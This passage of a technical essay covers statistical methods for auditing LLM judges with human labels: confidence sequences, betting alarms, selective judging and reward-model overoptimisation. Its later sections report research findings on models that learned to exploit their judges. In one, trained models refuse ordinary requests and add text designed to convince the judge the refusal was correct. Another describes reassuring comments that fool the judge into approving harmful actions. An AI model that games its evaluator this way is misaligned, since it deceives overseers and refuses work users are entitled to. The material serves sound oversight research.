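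The audit probability may depend on every earlier label, since those are known before the draw. It must not depend on the case's own label, because the calculation works only if the logged probability is the true chance of an audit, whatever the person would answer. Suppose the log shows 20%, but staff add cases that look wrong to them and drop dull ones. If the real chance is 30% when a person would disagree with the judge and 10% otherwise, each disagreement counts one and a half times on average, and a true disagreement rate of 2% would be estimated at 3% on average. The prediction, like the stake in a bet, must also be fixed before the label arrives.

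Averaging the audited labels without weights gives a wrong estimate even when the log is accurate. Ao and colleagues prove that the error can persist no matter how many labels are collected, and that it can reverse the ranking of two systems.

### What AAELI saved on Chatbot Arena

The most relevant test of AAELI measured how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. It used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and predictions based on the outputs of three cheaper models. The true agreement rate was about 62%. AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average to get an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best rival, an active method designed to tolerate poor predictions, needed about 1,100. For every method, the confidence sequence contained the true rate at every step in more than 95% of runs.

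The 21% saving is relative to other methods that use models and allow continuous checking. An auditor who checked only once could get an interval of that width from about 360 random labels, without any models. By a bell-curve approximation, a confidence sequence that used only random labels and was tuned for this width would need roughly 870. The paper doesn't include such a comparison. The models' outputs were probably little help in predicting when people would agree with DeepSeek. In the paper's simulations, AAELI reached the same width with 620 labels, while the approximation gives about 920 for labels alone.

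All of these tests also had true averages between 50% and 62%, so they provide little evidence about a disagreement rate of 2%. A 5% floor would require at least 5,000 labels in the hypothetical month.

### Other methods and their assumptions

AAELI builds on Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès's active statistical inference (2024). Its audit probability rises with the model's expected error, as in Angelopoulos and colleagues' method for a fixed budget. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) applied active statistical inference to research on texts. They prompted a language model to rate its confidence in each annotation, and trained a second model on the human labels collected so far to estimate the expected error from that confidence.

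One of their tasks was to estimate how hedging words affect the perceived politeness of 5,480 online requests. Treating the model's annotations as human labels gave 90% intervals that contained the right value only 52% of the time. The active method was as precise as using 30% more human labels. Random auditing combined with the same annotations did worse than the human labels alone. That comparison overstates the benefit of choosing which cases to label, because the random version used the annotations at full weight while the active version could reduce their weight.

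Two other methods add predictions to sequential inference. Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron use prior beliefs about how accurate the predictions are to narrow a confidence sequence. In AAELI's simulations with random auditing, their method needed more labels than AAELI, which saved about 30%. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert's prediction-powered e-values are more general. An e-value is the wealth from a bet like those in the previous section. Lin and colleagues describe prediction-powered e-values as a general way to build predictions into such bets without losing the guarantee.

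In October 2026, Lin and colleagues also tested their own method, ATLAS, on 30,908 images from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing vision models. Of these images, 8.09% were labeled wrong. Estimating that share to within two percentage points typically took 1,394 expert reviews, compared with 1,539 when ATLAS chose the images at random. This saved 9% of the reviews, compared with 26% on the wildlife records. On ImageNet, ATLAS had to estimate the error rates of 964 groups with about 32 images each, which probably explains much of the difference.

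| Method | How it chooses cases for people | When the interval is valid | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAELI | By the predicted uncertainty of the human label | After every case | Independent cases from an unchanging population, correct labels |
| Active inference, as Gligorić and colleagues use it | By the predicted error of the model | At one look, with a large sample | Independent cases from one population |
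| Kilian and colleagues | It doesn't adapt the choice | After every label, but only approximately | Independent cases from one population |
| ATLAS | By the predicted uncertainty within each group | After every label | A fixed dataset, correct expert labels |

Dropping the guarantee can save many more labels. To estimate a biodiversity score from the wildlife records, ATLAS needed 1,625 reviews, while a Bayesian version that relied on a model of the errors needed 250. The Bayesian interval contained the true score when sampling stopped in 96 of 100 runs. But it contained the true score at every check in only 71 runs, so an operator who acted on interim results would have been misled much more often.

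### When labels arrive late

People may take hours or days to return a label, and difficult cases may take longest. An auditor who updates the estimate with whatever has come back will then hear about the easy cases first. Ao and colleagues prove that a confidence sequence stays valid if the auditor widens it on each side by

labels still outstanding / (audit floor × cases so far).

This assumes that every missing label has the worst possible value, so it needs no assumption about which labels are late. But it is far too cautious when disagreements are rare. With a floor of 0.25% and 20 labels outstanding at the end of the invented month, it adds 20 / (0.0025 × 100,000) = 8 percentage points on each side.

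It is usually better to process the cases in order and report the interval as it stood just before the oldest case still awaiting a label. A confidence sequence is valid at all times simultaneously, so this earlier interval is valid too. If labels take up to two days, the reported interval can be up to two days old. In either approach, the system has to log the audit probability when it requests the label, because the audit rule may have changed by the time the label comes back.

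### When the disagreement rate moves

AAELI and ATLAS assume that the quantity they estimate is constant, but in a deployed system it may change because users find new tasks and developers update the agents. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 2% of actions for six months and on 5% in the seventh, for an average of 2.4%. Some confidence sequences, such as Chugg and Ramdas's formula, remain valid for this running average. But the average covers the judge's whole record, and an operator deciding whether to keep using the judge needs the rate for the seventh month.

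A betting sequence that tests fixed rates doesn't reliably cover even the average. No single rate fits both periods, so the bets may eventually rule out every candidate and leave an empty interval. An empty interval is evidence of a change, since it would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate had stayed constant.

The simplest remedy is to start a new sequence every month. Each sequence then describes recent actions, but its interval is wider, and it still averages a change in the middle of the month with the days before it.

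### Several groups and new versions

An overall rate can hide a decline in the judge's performance for one customer or one kind of tool. To watch ten groups with a 5% risk of any false alarm, the auditor can give each group a tenth of that risk, as Ao and colleagues do when they compare several systems. Each group's wealth then has to reach 200 instead of 20 before the auditor raises an alarm.

Monitoring each group separately delays alarms because the threshold is stricter and the groups share the labels. The earlier alarm for a rise in the disagreement rate from 1% to 3% took about 230 labels. With a threshold of 200 it takes about 400, and if ten groups share 400 labels a month equally, each group needs ten months to collect them. An operator can watch one or two important groups closely by raising their audit probabilities, but can't do this for every group without collecting more labels.

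A new version of the judge needs a new confidence sequence, because the old one measures the previous version's mistakes. The human labels remain useful because they apply to the actions, whichever version judges them. Before the new version is put into use, the auditor can run it on past audited actions and weight the results using the logged probabilities. This gives an unbiased estimate of its disagreement rate on past traffic, provided its developers haven't trained it on those labels. The old labels can also still guide which cases to audit, which affects only the precision of the estimate.

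Comparing two versions directly takes few labels. Where they give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference between their disagreement rates comes from the actions on which they differ. Suppose they differ on 1,000 of the month's 100,000 actions, and people side with the new version on 120 of a random 200 of those. The new version's disagreement rate is then an estimated 0.2 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.07 points. Separate random samples of 400 labels for each version would give a standard error of about one point.

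### A schedule with an alarm

In the hypothetical month, the auditor can sort the actions into three groups: those the judge blocked, those it allowed but the second model flagged as risky, and the rest.

| Group | Actions | Audit probability | Expected labels | Expected disagreements found | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Allowed and flagged | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 24 | 50 |
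| Other allowed | 93,000 | 0.25% | about 233 | 0.75 | 400 |

This uses about 373 of the 400 labels, and the other 27 go to planted actions with known answers. The audit finds about 35 disagreements a month, while a random sample of the same size would find seven or eight. The standard error of the monthly disagreement rate is 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.73 for the random sample.

Suppose the operator wants an alarm if the disagreement rate goes above 3%. After each action, the auditor multiplies the wealth by

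1 + 0.004 × (score − 0.03),

where the score is 50 or 400 for a disagreement that the audit finds and 0 for every other action. A disagreement in the first two groups multiplies the wealth by about 1.2 and one in the last group by about 2.6. Any other action multiplies it by 0.99988. At a true rate of 3% the score averages 0.03, so the game is fair.

A single game started in January would soon become useless, because its wealth shrinks by a factor of about 160 in a typical month when the rate is 2%. If the rate rose to 5% after six months, the game would need roughly six more months to recover its losses and raise an alarm.

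The auditor can avoid this by dividing the starting wealth into twelve equal parts and opening a new game with one part each month. The alarm goes off when the total across all games reaches 20 times the starting wealth. Together the games still form one fair game, so the chance of a false alarm during the year is at most 5% if the rate never exceeds 3%. To set off the alarm by itself, a game must multiply its stake by 240, but it starts without losses from earlier months.

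How soon the alarm comes depends on where the new mistakes are. If the disagreement rate rises from 2% to 5% at the start of a month, and rises proportionally in all three groups, the alarm takes roughly one month. If all the new mistakes are in the third group, where neither the judge nor the risk score flags a problem, it takes about 2.6 months. An ordinary random audit with the same number of labels would take about 2.6 months in either case. A rise that starts mid-month can add about two weeks.

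When a label is late, the auditor counts it as an agreement and corrects the wealth if it turns out to be a disagreement. Since a disagreement can only raise the wealth, a late label can delay the alarm but can't cause a false one.

Wrong labels can cause false alarms. With the 1% of random labelling errors assumed earlier, the measured disagreement rate is 2.96%, almost at the limit. The operator should therefore allow for the labellers' error rate when setting the limit, but 27 planted actions a month are too few to measure that rate quickly. Most of the false disagreements that affect the alarm come from the third group, where about two wrong labels a month each count as 400 disagreements. Getting a second blind opinion on every disagreement in that group would take only a few extra labels a month. It would remove most of these false disagreements, but it wouldn't find any real ones that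 the first labeller missed.

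## Guarantees for the verdicts the judge is allowed to settle

An alarm warns the operator that the judge has got worse, but some of a poor judge's verdicts may still be reliable, and human labels can help to find them. In selective judging, the judge settles the cases where it is reliable enough and escalates the rest. An ordinary audit estimates the agreement rate over all cases, whatever it turns out to be. Here the operator fixes the agreement rate first, and the labels determine how many cases the judge may settle. A target of 90% means

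P(human label matches the verdict | the judge settles the case) ≥ 0.9.

The target doesn't cover the escalated cases.

This target would be far too easy if applied to all the verdicts in the invented month together, since even a judge that allowed everything would meet it. It is more useful for the 2,000 blocks, of which only 75% are right. The operator could let the judge carry out a block alone only where people would agree with it at least 90% of the time, and have a person confirm the other blocks. Allowed actions would need a much stricter target, such as 99.9%, and it would take thousands of labels to show that the judge meets it.

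### Testing thresholds from strict to lenient

The procedure needs a confidence score for each verdict, such as the probability the judge assigns to it. It then runs as follows:

1. The auditor lists some confidence thresholds in advance, from strict to lenient.
2. People label a random sample of past cases, called the calibration set.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, the auditor counts the labelled cases at or above it and the disagreements among them.
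4. The threshold passes if the exact binomial upper limit on the disagreement rate is at most 10%.
5. The auditor moves on to the next threshold and stops at the first failure.
6. The last threshold that passed goes into use. If none passed, the judge escalates everything.

Suppose people label 400 random blocks from recent months, and the operator accepts a 10% risk that the threshold misses the target. The upper limits then have 90% confidence. The auditor can't see the last column of the table.

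| Lowest confidence settled | Labelled blocks | Disagreements | Upper limit | Result | True disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 6.5% | passes | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 140 | 6 (4.3%) | 7.4% | passes | 4.3% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 (6.0%) | 8.8% | passes | 6.0% |
| 0.80 | 260 | 22 (8.5%) | 11.1% | fails | 9.0% |
| 0.70 | 280 | 27 (9.6%) | 12.3% | not tested | 11.0% |
| Any | 400 | 100 (25%) | over 25% | not tested | 25.0% |

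The judge may therefore settle blocks on which its confidence is at least 0.90. About 1,000 of the month's 2,000 blocks qualify, and about 60 of the judge's verdicts on them will be wrong. People review the other 1,000 at $4 each, for a total of $4,000. A threshold of 0.80 would also have met the target and saved 300 of these reviews, but 260 labels were too few to show it.

An auditor who skipped the test and took the most lenient threshold with at most 10% disagreement in the sample would choose 0.70, where the true rate is 11%. About a third of samples show at most 10% disagreement at that threshold, but only about 3% pass the test. With a finer list of thresholds, the untested choice has a true rate above 10% in roughly half of all samples, because the list includes a threshold with a true rate just above 10%, where the sample rate is below 10% almost half the time.

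Testing several thresholds doesn't require a stricter standard for each, because they are tested in a fixed order, starting with the strictest. To approve any threshold that misses the target, the procedure must pass the strictest threshold that misses it, and the exact limit lets that happen at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the confidence scores are useless. The auditor does have to start with a threshold that at least 22 labelled cases reach. With fewer, the first test fails even if there are no disagreements, and the judge settles nothing.

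### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) introduced this procedure for language model judges in *Trust or Escalate*. Their judges chose the better of two summaries or chatbot answers. Where several people had labelled a pair, the majority's choice was the reference. To get a confidence score, they prompted the model five times, each time with examples of choices to imitate, and averaged the probabilities. They call the five prompted versions of the model simulated annotators.

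Another setup used a cascade of three models. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges first. Cases on which it isn't confident enough go to GPT-3.5, and those that GPT-3.5 leaves unsettled go to GPT-4. The auditor calibrates each model's confidence threshold on the cases that the earlier models left unsettled. Each threshold gets a third of the 10% risk, so the risk that at least one misses the target is at most 10%.

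Jung and colleagues used 500 human labels for calibration and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. A run succeeded if the judge's agreement with humans on the test cases it settled reached the target.

| Method | Summaries, 90% target: settled | Runs that succeeded | Chatbot answers, 85% target: settled | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
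| GPT-4, best-looking threshold | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4, stated confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

As the argument above predicts, the best-looking threshold failed to meet the guarantee about half the time. The cascade met it while settling about as many cases. It cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every chatbot pair when it used five prompts per model. With one prompt per model, it cost a third less than GPT-4 and still settled 60.9% of the pairs.

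The pairs the judge settled were also easier for people. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five new labels per pair, on average 90% of labellers agreed with the majority on settled pairs and 82% on the others. The judge's high agreement with people on settled pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on the rest.

### On average, or for the set in hand

*Trust or Escalate* guarantees that at least 90% of the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn lead to a threshold that meets the target. A weaker guarantee limits only the average disagreement over all those possible sets. A method could meet a 10% limit on the average if half of the sets led to 8% disagreement and the other half led to 12%. An operator with a set from the second half would then have 12% disagreement, which is above the limit.

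*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the weaker guarantee so that the judge can settle more cases. For a 10% limit, each settled calibration case subtracts 0.1 from a running total if the human agrees with the judge and adds 0.9 if not. The method uses the most lenient threshold with a total of −1 or less. In the example, the 0.70 threshold has 253 agreements and 27 disagreements, so its total is −25.3 + 24.3 = −1, which is low enough. The judge would settle 1,400 blocks instead of 1,000, but 11% of those verdicts would be wrong.

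SCOPE's other contribution is a better confidence score. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so SCOPE shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities it gives each answer. If the judge gives the first answer 90% in both orders, each answer averages 50%, and SCOPE treats the case as uncertain.

Badshah and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 pairs from each of MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and used half of the pairs for calibration. At a 10% limit, SCOPE let the judges settle between 24.6% of cases (Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench) and 98.3% (Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench), with an average disagreement of 9.7% to 9.9%. Because these averages are so close to the limit, disagreement probably exceeded it for many individual calibration sets. Choosing the best-looking threshold on a simpler confidence score gave up to 12.4%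 disagreement and let Qwen2.5-7B settle only 10.2% of cases on MT-Bench. SCOPE's rule is stricter than choosing the best-looking threshold when both use the same score, so the judge must have settled more cases with SCOPE because of the new score.

The proof of SCOPE's guarantee has a gap because it treats a new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, even though the method has already chosen its threshold to suit the calibration cases. Suppose the confidence scores are pure noise and the judge disagrees with people on 20% of cases. About one time in nine, the ten most confident calibration cases will all be agreements, which is enough for the method to settle some cases. On average, the judge will still disagree with people on 20% of the cases settled.

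Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains why such rules are difficult: making the threshold more lenient can raise or lower the error rate. He proves that a similar rule exceeds its limit *α* on average by at most

2 × max(*α*, 1 − *α*) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of calibration cases and *K* is the furthest the threshold can move in the confidence ranking when the auditor removes one case. With 1,000 cases, a 10% limit and an average *K* of five, the excess is at most 0.9 percentage points. A score that ranks cases well keeps *K* small, which may be why SCOPE stayed within its limit in practice. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the average guarantee also holds approximately when the calibration set is large compared with the number of thresholds.

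### Choosing among more than two answers

Both methods compare two answers at a time. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) extends the approach to judges that pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. With so many candidates, the judge spreads its probability across many answers, so its highest probability becomes a poor predictor of whether people would agree with its choice.

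The method first uses the calibration set to measure how far down the judge's ranking the human favourite tends to be, and makes a shortlist just long enough to include the favourite 90% of the time. The judge then picks from the shortlist and settles the case only if its first choice is far enough ahead of its second. To calibrate this margin, the method starts strict and becomes more lenient, aiming for 90% agreement when the favourite is on the shortlist. The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement.

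This multiplication is valid only if the favourite is on the shortlist at least as often in settled cases as in all cases. Li and colleagues found that this held in all six settings they checked. The shortlist's 90% is also only an average over calibration sets, so the combined guarantee isn't fully of the stronger kind.

With ten candidates, three judges and four datasets, the method settled 40–72% of cases and met the 81% target in 94–97% of runs. Without the shortlist, the same scoring method settled 30–58% of cases and met the target in 58–79% of runs. Part of the improvement must come from better choices rather than better abstention. On summaries, GPT-OSS-120B settled 70% of cases with 89% agreement, so it picked the human favourite in at least 62% of all cases, compared with 58% when it settled every case without the method.

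### What can go wrong with a valid guarantee

The guarantee is an average over settled cases, so it can hold even if the judge is usually wrong about one group. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 blocks that the judge settles each month come from one team's deployment script, and 48 of those are wrong, as are 12 of the other 920. Overall agreement is 94%, well above the target, but the judge is wrong about this team 60% of the time. A separate guarantee for the team would need more labels, because only about 16 of the 200 labelled blocks above the threshold would come from its script. Even if the judge agreed with the human labels on all 16, that would be fewer than the 22 agreements needed.

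The calibration cases also have to resemble the cases to come. Jung and colleagues tested a mismatch by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and judging answers from others. In that test, 91.0% of runs still met the 85% target, although the judges settled only 55.4% of cases. The mismatch was mild because the questions still came from the same website. A new version of an agent, or a new kind of task, could change the cases much more. The operator has to keep auditing a random sample of settled blocks, because the labels people give when they review escalated blocks can't be used to check whether the settled verdicts are still right. The operator can then use the betting alarm to test whether the disagreement rate among settled blocks has risen above 10%.

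If a confidence score ranks cases badly, the judge can settle few of them. If the scores in the invented month were pure noise, about 25% of blocks would be wrong at every threshold, and the judge would almost always have to escalate all of them. When Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B alone, it settled 5.6% of the summary pairs and none of the chatbot pairs, even with the best-looking threshold.

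*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to produce a better confidence score. The test used pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and counted how often the second had the higher confidence. On HH-RLHF, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, this happened in 48% of pairs with Mistral-7B's own probabilities, barely better than chance, and in 33% with the trained score. But the network needed about 3,000 training examples per dataset, six times as many as the calibration set.

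Jin and colleagues also report that the procedure from *Trust or Escalate* met an 85% target on HH-RLHF in only 37–47% of runs, and that their score raised this to 43–52%. When they used the models' own probabilities, the judges settled more than half of the cases and never met the target. They attribute such failures to bad ranking, as Li and colleagues do for judges without a shortlist. Bad ranking alone can't explain them, because the strict-to-lenient test limits the risk of missing the target to 10% however badly the score ranks. Small test sets would cause some failures by chance, but far fewer than this. The calibration cases may have differed from the test cases, or the experiments may not have followed the fixed order of tests. An operator can check for either problem by labelling a fresh random sample of settled cases before relying on the threshold.

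## Reusing audit labels for training, and training systems against the judge

Human labels that measure a judge are also useful for improving it, but using the same labels for both makes the judge look better than it is. In the invented month, the 400 audited actions typically include eight disagreements. Suppose an engineer reads those eight and edits the judge's prompt until the judge gets them right. The edited judge has no disagreements on the same 400 actions, so its disagreement rate seems to be below 0.75% by the rule of three. But if the edits fixed only a tenth of the month's other 1,992 disagreements, the true rate is about 1.8%.

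The same thing can happen when nobody reads individual cases. Suppose the engineer tries 20 prompts that all have a true disagreement rate of 2%, and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements on the 400 labels. If the prompts' mistakes were unrelated, the chosen prompt would have about three disagreements on average, a measured rate of about 0.8%. Real prompts for the same model share many mistakes, so the measured rate is usually closer to 2%.

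Arawjo notes that tools for building judges rarely separate the labels that tune a judge from those that validate it. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a common cycle in which reviewed failures lead to a new prompt, which exposes further failures. This is a sensible way to improve a judge, but the reviewed cases can no longer be used to evaluate it. *CogEvol* (2026), a project that generates educational web pages, used agreement with human ratings both to choose the judge's prompt and to validate the judge. If the same 128 rated pages served both purposes, the reported agreement is probably too high.

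### Keeping some labels back

The simplest remedy is to split the labels at random before anyone looks at them, then tune the judge on one part and measure it on the other. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did this with 30 labelled samples. It took examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of them, and the judge's average alignment with human scores on the other 10 rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The comparison is fair, but 10 samples are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the increase.

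Splitting the labels makes the measurement less precise. If 200 of the 400 labels are used for training, the standard error of a 2% disagreement rate rises from 0.70 to 0.99 percentage points. In *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) worked out how to divide labels when estimating an average human rating. They trained a language model to predict wine ratings, then used the remaining labels to correct its predictions by PPI. Each extra label helps less than the one before, in both training and correction, so it is usually best to use some for each. Their method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than an estimate from human labels alone.

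Ye and colleagues got part of the saving by training the model to reduce only the variance of its errors. Ordinary training also penalises a constant bias, but PPI removes that anyway. The change lowered the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%. Reducing only variance would be a bad goal for a judge that decides cases, since a judge that is consistently too lenient lets harmful actions through.

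*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) got its best results when it kept 60% to 80% of its 1,000 human responses for correction.

### Using every label for both purposes

Cross-fitting avoids having to choose. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into, say, ten equal groups and train ten judges, each on all the groups but one. With 400 labels, each judge trains on 360 and faces the 40 it has never seen. The estimated human block rate is

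average verdict of the ten judges on the unlabelled actions + average of (*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*) over the labelled ones,

where *yᵢ* is the human label on action *i* and *fᵢ* is the verdict of the one judge that did not train on it. This is PPI with ten judges, and it stays unbiased because no judge trained on the labels that correct it. A single split into halves would give a judge trained on 200 labels and a correction based on the other 200. Cross-fitting gives judges trained on 360 and a correction based on all 400.

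Zrnic and Candès tested this on satellite images of the Amazon, using 319 to 957 plots of land labelled as deforested or not through field visits. Cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than either a single split or the labels alone. The intervals also varied less from one random split to another.

Cross-fitting suits the human block rate, which doesn't depend on the judge used to estimate it. The disagreement rate does depend on the judge, and cross-fitting measures its average over ten judges, each trained on 360 of the 400 labels. The operator would probably deploy an eleventh judge trained on all 400, which is likely to be slightly better but hasn't been tested on held-out labels. Cross-fitting also requires automatic tuning, because an engineer who has read all the disagreements would be influenced by the held-out ones when tuning each judge.

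### Testing each verdict before training on its label

A judge that keeps learning can use the same labels for testing and training if it is tested on each label before training on it. A continuous audit already logs each verdict before a person labels the action, so the system only has to record whether the verdict and label match before adding the label to the training data. No label can influence the verdict it is compared with, so Christiano's random labels can both train the predictor and measure it.

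The resulting estimate is an average over all the versions of the judge that were in use. Suppose the operator retrains the judge after every 100 labels, and each version handles a quarter of the month's actions:

| Version | Labels it trained on | True disagreement rate | Expected disagreements in its 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4% | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 3% | 3 |
| 3 | 200 | 2% | 2 |
| 4 | 300 | 1% | 1 |

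The 400 labels contain ten disagreements on average, which gives an estimated disagreement rate of 2.5%. This is right for the month's verdicts as a whole, but version 4 is much better than that, and version 5, which was trained on all 400 labels, has not been tested. Like any running average, the estimate could just as easily hide a recent decline.

To estimate how often the latest version disagrees with humans, an operator has to use labels collected for that version. One disagreement in version 4's 100 labels gives an exact interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% for its disagreement rate. Retraining less often gives each version more labels but leaves known mistakes uncorrected for longer.

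### Choosing the output the judge likes best

Even an estimate from untouched labels can become inaccurate if the judge's scores influence the outputs. Suppose an agent proposes several actions at each step and carries out the one the judge scores highest. The proposals are like the actions in the invented month. Of the 1,500 missed actions, 500 contain a reassuring comment that makes the judge score them above every harmless action. The judge scores the other 1,000 below every harmless action it allows.

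A single proposal has a 0.5% chance of containing the comment. With *n* proposals, the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. If one does, the judge will pick that proposal.

| Proposals per step | Disagreement rate on the chosen action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 39% |

A little selection helps because it avoids most of the judge's ordinary mistakes. More selection favors the mistakes the judge is most confident about. The judge is the same in every row, and an audit of randomly chosen proposals would give 2% for every row.

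Training a system on the judge's scores has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring outputs more common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller judges on most of these. They then optimised a language model against those judges, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of *n* answers. The judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

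For best-of-*n*, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

*d* (α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.) The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The constants α and β depend on the judge. Larger judges and more training labels generally gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula with up to 1,000 answers per question and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

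They attribute the effect to two causes. Picking answers with high scores also picks answers that the judge overrates by chance, so the gains are smaller than they appear. The eventual fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the judge trained on, which it scores less accurately.

### High agreement before training, poor results after

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b labelled the data for a range of smaller judges in place of people. One of these judges, which gave its score without reasoning first, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b on held-out answers. The researchers then trained three language models against such judges. Most reached the top score of 9 from their judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually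 fell.

Judges that reasoned before scoring had almost the same agreement, 0.86 and 0.89, but the models trained against them also received very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. However, when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text designed to convince a judge that the refusal was correct. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's creative writing to a baseline's about 90% of the time.

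Agreement measured beforehand did not predict any of this. A judge without reasoning but with a written rubric for each question had an alpha of 0.90, the highest of the judges compared here, and training against it still failed. The same outputs also fooled a second model, so it was not an adequate check either, but reading a small sample revealed the problem at once.

Studies with human labels are rarer and smaller. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) checked its judges on 50 samples from an existing collection of conversations, and models trained on a judge's scores later learned to exploit it. *PROBE* (2026), which studies whether agents follow policies, checked a judge that had supplied scores during training. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and disagreed on one. Of the other 207, the judge reported violations in 77% and the humans in 20%. Without a similar check from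 before training, we cannot tell whether training widened the gap or the judge was already this strict.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Three researchers rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge's alpha with them was 0.786, close to the 0.807 they had with one another. But this judge only evaluated the models, and a different judge supplied the training reward. The researchers also picked the responses to cover a wide range of scores, so 0.786 doesn't estimate agreement on typical outputs.

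### Refreshing the judge with new labels

Developers can collect new human labels on the trained system's outputs, retrain the judge and continue training the system. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that versions of Claude and Llama were trained with this kind of loop. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting training into *k* rounds with a fresh judge in each adds β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to four would therefore raise the score as much as going from four to sixteen.

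Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining the judge and then training a system against it, using small models and a larger model in place of human labelers. The gap between the judge's scores and the larger model's narrowed from round to round. For most methods the gains faded after the third round, and some gap remained after the fourth. Training the judge on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Restarting the system from its original version each round was safest, because systems that had learned to exploit one judge often failed to recover under the next.

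Updating the judge more often can save many labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared a judge trained once, one retrained after every 25,600 labels and one updated after every 64. Their best method combined the most frequent updates with a rule for choosing which answers to label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it did as well as the method that trained the judge only once did with 200,000. A model both simulated the human choices and measured the results, so the improvement might be smaller with real people.

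The labels from that method could not double as an audit. It requests a label on the pair of answers the judge is most uncertain about, so pairs on which the judge is confidently wrong are unlikely to be labeled. An operator who trains this way needs a separate random sample to measure the judge's disagreement with humans.

### Judges facing newer models

A judge can become outdated even if nobody trains a system against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. Both answers came from the same model and were checked against the known solution. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones.

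Harder cases could explain some of that loss, but not all of it, because judges trained on the newer answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those answers than judges trained on older ones. Updating an old judge with newer answers recovered most or all of this advantage for two of the three models tested, and about half for the third. The judges also usually did worse, by up to 10.2 points, on problems they had not seen in training.

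### Auditing the system as it is now

The audit has to sample from the current system's final outputs, after any selection by the judge. Labels from last month come from an earlier version of the agent, and labels on rejected proposals don't cover the actions the agent carries out.

If the number of proposals per step in the example went from one to sixteen, 100 labels on the chosen actions would be a useful first check. The sample would contain six or more disagreements about 79% of the time at the new disagreement rate of 7.7%, but less than 2% of the time at the old rate of 2%. Detecting smaller changes takes more labels, and the betting alarm can monitor for them between updates.

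Checks at the start and midpoint of training may not be enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, probably because the models had learned to exploit the judges. The full 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so a check every 100 steps would have required new labels every ten hours. Fifty labels per check would have been enough to notice a trick that appeared in nearly every output, but not one that appeared in 1% of them.

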